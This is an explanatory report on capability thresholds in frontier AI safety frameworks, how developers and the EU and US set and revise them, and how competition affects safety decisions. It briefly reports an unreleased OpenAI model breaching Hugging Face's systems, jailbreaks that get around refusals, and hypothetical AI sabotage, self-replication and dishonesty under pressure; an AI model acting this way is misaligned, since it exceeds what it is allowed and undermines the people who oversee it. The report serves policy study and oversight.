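# Capability thresholds for frontier AI and the race between developers

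## What a capability threshold is and who uses one

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which specified safeguards must be in place. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached one. In tests led by security experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's published rules then required stronger protections before release, and the company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber functions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

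Press coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed OpenAI's account, so the evidence for the designation is largely the company's own. Such evidence usually comes from the developer, which writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

Astra is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The cutoff for "near" is a convention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at a year behind the best. Developers train such a model by adjusting its weights, an enormous set of internal numbers, until it predicts text well. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

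Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with open weights, and nobody can recall it. The difference matters for safety because a person who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out.

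An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra also did well on that test, during which it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

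For weapons, the more informative measure is uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant expertise the model and some basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use harmless substitutes for the pathogen or just ask the model questions about biology. The result also depends on the baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at one time compared full access to its model with the online resources available in 2023 and allowed the hypothetical attacker a year.

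Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting users and securing its weights. None of them is completely reliable. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring as a backup for when the model fails to refuse.

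### Three kinds of trigger

OpenAI's rule for Astra concerns what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The rule does not mention how likely an attack is or how much damage it would cause.

A risk threshold directly sets the level of harm that is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The equivalent for AI might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given sum of economic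 damage. Filling in the numbers is hard for AI because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the component failure records that nuclear engineers can use.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than on the model's abilities or the harm it could cause. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on their providers. A developer can forecast the amount before training starts, and outsiders can check it. But Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from a company that builds models, objects that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about the proper role of compute thresholds, and some warned that developers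 could game the figure. They widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

Koessler and colleagues would use all three kinds of threshold. Compute is a first filter to pick out models for closer evaluation. Capability is the main trigger for safeguards because evaluators can measure it better than they can measure risk. The risk threshold underlies both. A developer or regulator decides how much harm is tolerable, identifies the ways a model could cause it, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where harm would exceed that limit.

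Developers have mostly skipped the first step. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, finds that company policies typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. A capability threshold therefore tends to rest on an unwritten judgement about acceptable harm, which makes it hard for an outsider to argue that the threshold is too high or too low.

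### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if a model reaches a specified capability. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment, a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even keep the model until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

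Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities within a year can sign the same promise as people who think such capabilities will never arrive. The doubters expect the promise to require little of them beyond running the tests.

It is hard to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators usually set tasks that are easier than the real one, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it has the ability. Developers therefore leave a margin and act when a model seems close to a threshold. In 2025, several put stronger safeguards on new models because testing could not rule out that the models had crossed one. OpenAI took the same position on Astra in August 2026, some weeks before it confirmed the designation.

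A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes two decisions in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first is whether the model has the ability, and the second is whether it is safe enough to deploy or train further once safeguards are in place. Astra had the ability, but OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm and released the model.

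### How the frameworks spread

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. Documents like these, which tie capability thresholds to safeguards, have different names but can all be called "safety frameworks".

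Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company agrees not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, however, and each company decides for itself what is intolerable, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may also revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

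Four more companies had joined by March 2025, and METR counted twelve published policies. Of these, nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development. xAI's draft had thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment or development. Bengio and colleagues note that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain scarce. But the European Union and California have begun to write parts of the practice into law.

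### Why biology, cyberattack and AI research

METR found that most policies plan for the same dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Many extend the first to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum gives four reasons for choosing these dangers. The model must add something that existing tools do not provide. The harm must be very large, such as many people harmed or tens of billions of dollars lost. There must be a credible path to that harm. Finally, the damage must be sudden or irreversible, so that a developer cannot wait for the first case before responding.

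Biological weapons fit this description closely. The expertise they require has kept them in the hands of a few well-resourced groups, and a language model might supply that expertise. A cyberattack can hit many critical systems at once. Automated research differs because its harm is indirect. If AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), every other danger may arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. This process also has no historical precedent, so the case for a credible path to harm rests more on argument than on evidence.

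Developers have not settled whether some capabilities belong on the list. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it from the second, while Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025. Harms that are already common, such as fake intimate images, get less attention in the frameworks.

Requiring a model to add something new also ties thresholds to competition. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. A developer that compares its models with what was available on a fixed date may fall behind rivals who take fewer precautions. If it compares them with whatever others have released since, each new model may add only a little risk while the total keeps rising. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

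### The developers

Building a leading model costs billions of dollars. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a commentary on the industry, counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders. Anthropic has restricted one model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that do defensive security work. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and by the end of that month had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Google, which makes the Gemini models, withheld the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The commentary judged harshly that Meta, the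 owner of Facebook, had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and it placed xAI, which makes Grok, among the companies getting poor value for their money.

The main Chinese developers are known for releasing their models' weights openly. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes DeepSeek, whose models are popular with hackers; Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Z.AI, which makes GLM; and Tencent, which makes Hy4. This openness may be declining, since Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights.

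### Four views

By late November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely, according to unnamed sources cited in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. There are four competing views on who should set the threshold and whether developers should slow down.

One approach leaves thresholds to the developers, who know their models best and can try out rules before a regulator fixes them. The Carnegie Endowment also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards because they cannot release a powerful model without them.

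Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, argue that regulators are the most legitimate judges of how much risk a society should bear. Brundage and colleagues distrust companies "checking their own homework" and want independent auditors with access to confidential information. On this second view, the law should set the trigger, and someone other than the developer should check it.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a third proposal, that developers agree on common limits based partly on log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting the next token, or fragment, of a text; lower is better). Developers would cross a limit only after their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal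 pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals and open-weight developers would accept such a cap. The fourth view starts from that doubt and holds that any developer or country that slows down will fall behind those that do not.

The first three can overlap. Anthropic has its own framework and has paused releases on its own, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

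Much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact. If tests cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold, a statute that relies on them has the same problem as a company policy. If rivals are only months behind, a developer that pauses alone gains months at most, and the value of the pause depends on why the rivals are so close and whether they would stop too. Competition may also affect safety decisions, and the evidence on this includes formal models, experiments and a record of what developers did when caution slowed them down.

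## The view that developers should set their own thresholds

Supporters of self-set thresholds point to what a developer knows about its own models. It can test a model throughout training, before anyone outside the company has access, and see what its own staff can do with it. It can also plan for abilities that no model has yet. OpenAI wrote its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when its models were well short of the dangerous levels the framework defined. The company wanted a guide for recognising those abilities and planning its response as they appeared.

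Companies can also revise their tests faster than a legislature can revise a law. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. Thirteen months later, Anthropic replaced them with a general duty to show that each model was well short of every threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early. Its best tests were changing so often that even its board could not practically approve them beforehand, according to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

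Anthropic's review of that first year illustrates this flexibility. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and more flexible rules, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A supporter would call this learning from experience, but the company also gave itself more time after missing its own deadline.

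Visible good practice by one developer may also lead rivals to adopt it, which is the "race to the top" that supporters hope for. Anthropic wanted its policy to be "exportable" so that it could serve as an example for other companies. Other companies did publish frameworks, but many of them had promised governments in Seoul that they would, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. The later frameworks also may not have been as strict as the first.

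Anthropic also values its policy as a "forcing function", meaning that a public goal gets teams to do work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out. In February 2026, for instance, it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It reached this goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is some evidence that public goals work, although Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

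### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred world-leading specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The third threshold covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough independence and cunning that they could plausibly commit sabotage that later has catastrophic results, and the fourth covers automated research.

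For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the two can differ greatly. At the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, called ASL-3, to a wider range of uses and will brief policymakers on the most likely threats. ASL-3 includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, vetting of trusted users and controls on access to the weights. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole protect models well enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak or steal them. That would probably require security at about level 4 of a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute.

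Anthropic says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. As a result, Anthropic's plan may fall short of what it believes safety requires.

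The threshold for automated research has the most exact definition. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also consider it crossed if AI capabilities advance at twice their previous rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally triple both their training compute and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is a factor of 9 a year, and doubling the rate would mean a gain of a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in a single year. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

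Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust need to approve the decision only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in it. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review.

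An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but may carry on in the meantime.

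None of this commits Anthropic to delay if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when competitive pressure would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

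It is less clear what those safeguards must be. A High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls, while a High rating for cyberattack also triggers protections against misuse when OpenAI offers the model to outsiders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, found that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level.

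OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) want OpenAI to remove management's power to override the group.

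The framework also has a clause on marginal risk, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly, but they would still let it drop to a level just above a careless rival's, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions hold.

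On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels it had imagined, mostly in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which one of the company's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

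Three months later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described several new practices. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and trains frontier models without live internet access. The post describes OpenAI's current practices but does not replace the framework.

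OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for regulators, explains how the company's practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the compute thresholds in those laws. OpenAI therefore still sets its own thresholds in this voluntary document, which it can change without asking a regulator.

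### Triggers based on ability and on added harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber triggers of three leading developers. OpenAI's triggers are based on what a model can do, while those of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are based on how much additional harm the model would cause.

| Developer and level | Trigger for cyberattack | Basis |
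|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working exploits; or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Ability |
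| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (since February 2026) | None; Anthropic tests for cyber abilities, but no result obliges it to add safeguards | None |

To see the difference, it helps to write out expected harm. For one kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it:

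added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm becomes $180 million, an increase of $80 million. A developer with a harm-based trigger must then decide whether $80 million is "severe". The added harm falls if the developer offers the model only to vetted organisations, because fewer attackers can use it, and may rise if the developer publishes the weights.

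None of these numbers affects whether a model reaches OpenAI's High level. A model that can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target is rated High even if few criminals would use it. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

Ability still matters a great deal for harm, because most attacks have several stages and every stage must succeed. If an attack has four stages, and each has a 70% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole attack works 24% of the time. A model that raises the chance of success at each stage to 80% raises the attack's overall chance to 41%.

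An ability trigger is easier to test than a harm trigger. Researchers can put a model in a simulated company network, such as one that takes 32 steps to attack, and count the steps it completes. Harm is harder to estimate, since even the current cost of cybercrime is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They describe their inputs for the effect of AI as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to calculate a usable threshold.

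Google's approach guards against what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep, because its baseline is always a world without generative AI. OpenAI specifies no baseline for its triggers, but its marginal-risk clause allows rivals' releases to affect the safeguards that follow a trigger.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When a Google model reaches a threshold, the company's framework requires it to protect the weights and make a safety case before general release. A corporate governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google can halt a deployment independently of top executives, but they credited the company with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. Google states that its framework will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection,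 which weakens the case for leaving each company to choose its own level.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, began with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. If a model would uniquely enable such an outcome and no safeguard could prevent it, Meta would stop development. If a model gave significant help without making the outcome possible by itself, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the strictest response depend on what other tools already offer, so that response might not apply to a model if a competitor's model were just as dangerous. Meta has since published a more detailed framework with provisions on loss of control. The Institute's reviewers welcomed the detail but still asked for measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance.

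xAI chose numbers. Its framework of August 2025 set a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the same questions can check such limits, which is hard to do with words like "severe" or "significant".

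But the weapons limit measures how often a model refuses, rather than how much it knows. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens meets the limit if it usually declines to share that knowledge, and someone who finds a jailbreak can still obtain it. The honesty limit is also generous, since a model that lies almost half the time passes. The greater weakness is that xAI's thresholds are effectively non-binding. In the summer of 2026, the Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of them to the company's decisions about deployment.

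### The Chinese laboratories

As of the summer of 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. Z.ai had promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its former name, Zhipu AI. The institute's reviewers found that Z.ai has procedures for responding to incidents and some protections for internal use of its models. They also found that Alibaba divides safety between the team that builds Qwen and a company-wide security team, and discloses more than its Chinese peers about how its models misbehave. The index does not cover Moonshot AI.

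These companies mostly defer to the Chinese government, which already regulates AI services. The reviewers described this strategy for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity." It also departs from the view that developers should set their own thresholds, because it leaves that decision to the government. This works only if the government sets thresholds for the dangers that safety frameworks address.

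Chinese companies have tried to regulate themselves. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments under an industry alliance. The commitments included testing their models for dangers and protecting their data and infrastructure, but the companies did not agree on capability thresholds.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework much closer to the Western ones. It has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, after which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment more tightly. A "red line" marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception by AI systems and uncontrolled AI research.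 It shows that Chinese researchers can write this kind of policy, but it does not bind the companies that make the most popular Chinese models.

### Independent grades

The research organisation SaferAI produced the most detailed grading of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 weighted criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

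Low scores are unsurprising in a field this young, and aviation may be too demanding a comparison. The paper therefore also estimates that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on each criterion. Companies could triple the median score by copying one another. Several years of visible examples had not led them to do so, which counts against the idea of a race to the top. The gap was largest for governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

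Stelling and colleagues graded written promises rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators, partly through a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, and the Institute averaged their grades.

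| Company | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's index gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− on frameworks, although neither company has one. The Institute explains that these grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek is subject to the same regulation and failed. The experts chose their own weights, so small differences between companies mean little. Companies also get credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the overall grade partly measures agreement with the Institute.

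Still, the two gradings, which used different methods, agree that Anthropic has the strongest framework, that most companies are far behind it, and that even the best frameworks lack measurable thresholds and independent checks.

### Who may rewrite the trigger

The main objection to self-set thresholds is that a company can change its threshold, and has the most reason to do so when one of its models is about to reach it.

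Anthropic's thresholds for automated research are a good test case. In March 2025, it had two, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy had only one such threshold, set much higher.

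In April, Anthropic further specified that to meet the threshold, AI must double the rate of progress in capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. In July it also excluded the case in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow progress enough that the overall rate holds steady.

Anthropic explained these changes by saying that doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress, and that if overall progress is steady, there may be no reason to expect the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to catch. It also said that the separate threshold for sabotage now covers some of the earlier concern about automated researchers. The changes since February 2026 have made this threshold harder to reach. Their timing does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, but an outsider who suspects that motive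 cannot rule it out.

The cyber threshold raises the same problem. Anthropic's 2025 policy named cyberattack as a possible danger but left the threshold and the safeguards for later. Anterola and colleagues found that the 2026 rewrite dropped the category. That same spring, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company restricted access to the model although its framework did not require this. A supporter can reply that good judgement worked without a written rule, but a voluntary restriction gives little assurance about what Anthropic or a less careful company would do next time.

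OpenAI has also simplified its scale, from four levels in its first framework to two, High and Critical, in its second. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that the Low and Medium levels had little practical effect, since OpenAI would release a Medium model anyway, but argues that they helped people think about how capable different models were.

Developers can reasonably defend changing their thresholds because some early triggers were wrong. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but the company later decided that these abilities did not justify the safeguards. A rule that forbade changes would have kept that mistake. Anthropic's board must approve every change in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes a log of changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report*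 (2026) for August has separate sections on the revised thresholds for automated research and new weapons. Outsiders can also improve the rules. The April clarification, for example, came after readers pointed out that the wording was ambiguous.

There is also a case for dropping promises a company no longer intends to keep. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that on balance it is better to be honest about constraints. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account. By the summer, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a race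 to the top, although it does not show that the others were following Anthropic's example.

Outsiders can see from a public log that a threshold has changed, but not whether the change was a correction or a concession. To judge that, they need a fixed reference, such as a risk threshold. If a company raised its capability threshold but could show that the risk remained below that limit, it could easily defend the change. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Until companies state such a limit, the public has to trust their explanations for the changes.

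Anthropic does not think that developers should set their own thresholds forever. It writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It sees national regulation as one way to do this, and voluntary review by auditors or standards bodies as a substitute in the meantime.

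## The view that the law should set the trigger

A voluntary framework binds only the companies that choose to write one, and only until they rewrite it. A statute binds reluctant developers too, so a careful developer loses less by complying. It also means that officials accountable to the public decide how much harm is tolerable.

Supporters of this view also want outside auditors to check the results, and Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a legislature acting today could order a fairly thorough audit, but not one that would reliably expose a company determined to mislead its auditors.

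A legal duty also needs a starting point that the developer and the regulator can both identify. Ability makes a poor one, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has built and tested it. By then, employees may be using the model and thieves may have tried to copy it. Training compute is easier to use because a developer can forecast it. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the recitals of the European Union's AI Act for the point that training takes so much planning that a provider should know before training ends whether its model will pass the threshold.

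### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

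The figure is only a presumption because the law is aimed at what models can do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the systemic-risk class covers the most advanced models at any given time and others of equivalent impact, and that 10²⁵ FLOP is an initial way of identifying them. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk.

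Designation allows the Commission to cover models that the compute threshold misses, so it could designate a model that used a tenth of the threshold compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and commercial reach. A model is presumed to have a large effect on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another clause of Article 51, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

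A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, running its own evaluations, and ordering a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

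The Act does not specify how much help with a pathogen is too much. Under the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, each company defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable. The law therefore determines who must have capability thresholds, but the developer still proposes where they lie, and a regulator can now reject the proposal.

### From the 2023 order to the state laws

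The federal government set a compute threshold before any American state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, so it would cover specialised models far smaller than the general ones.

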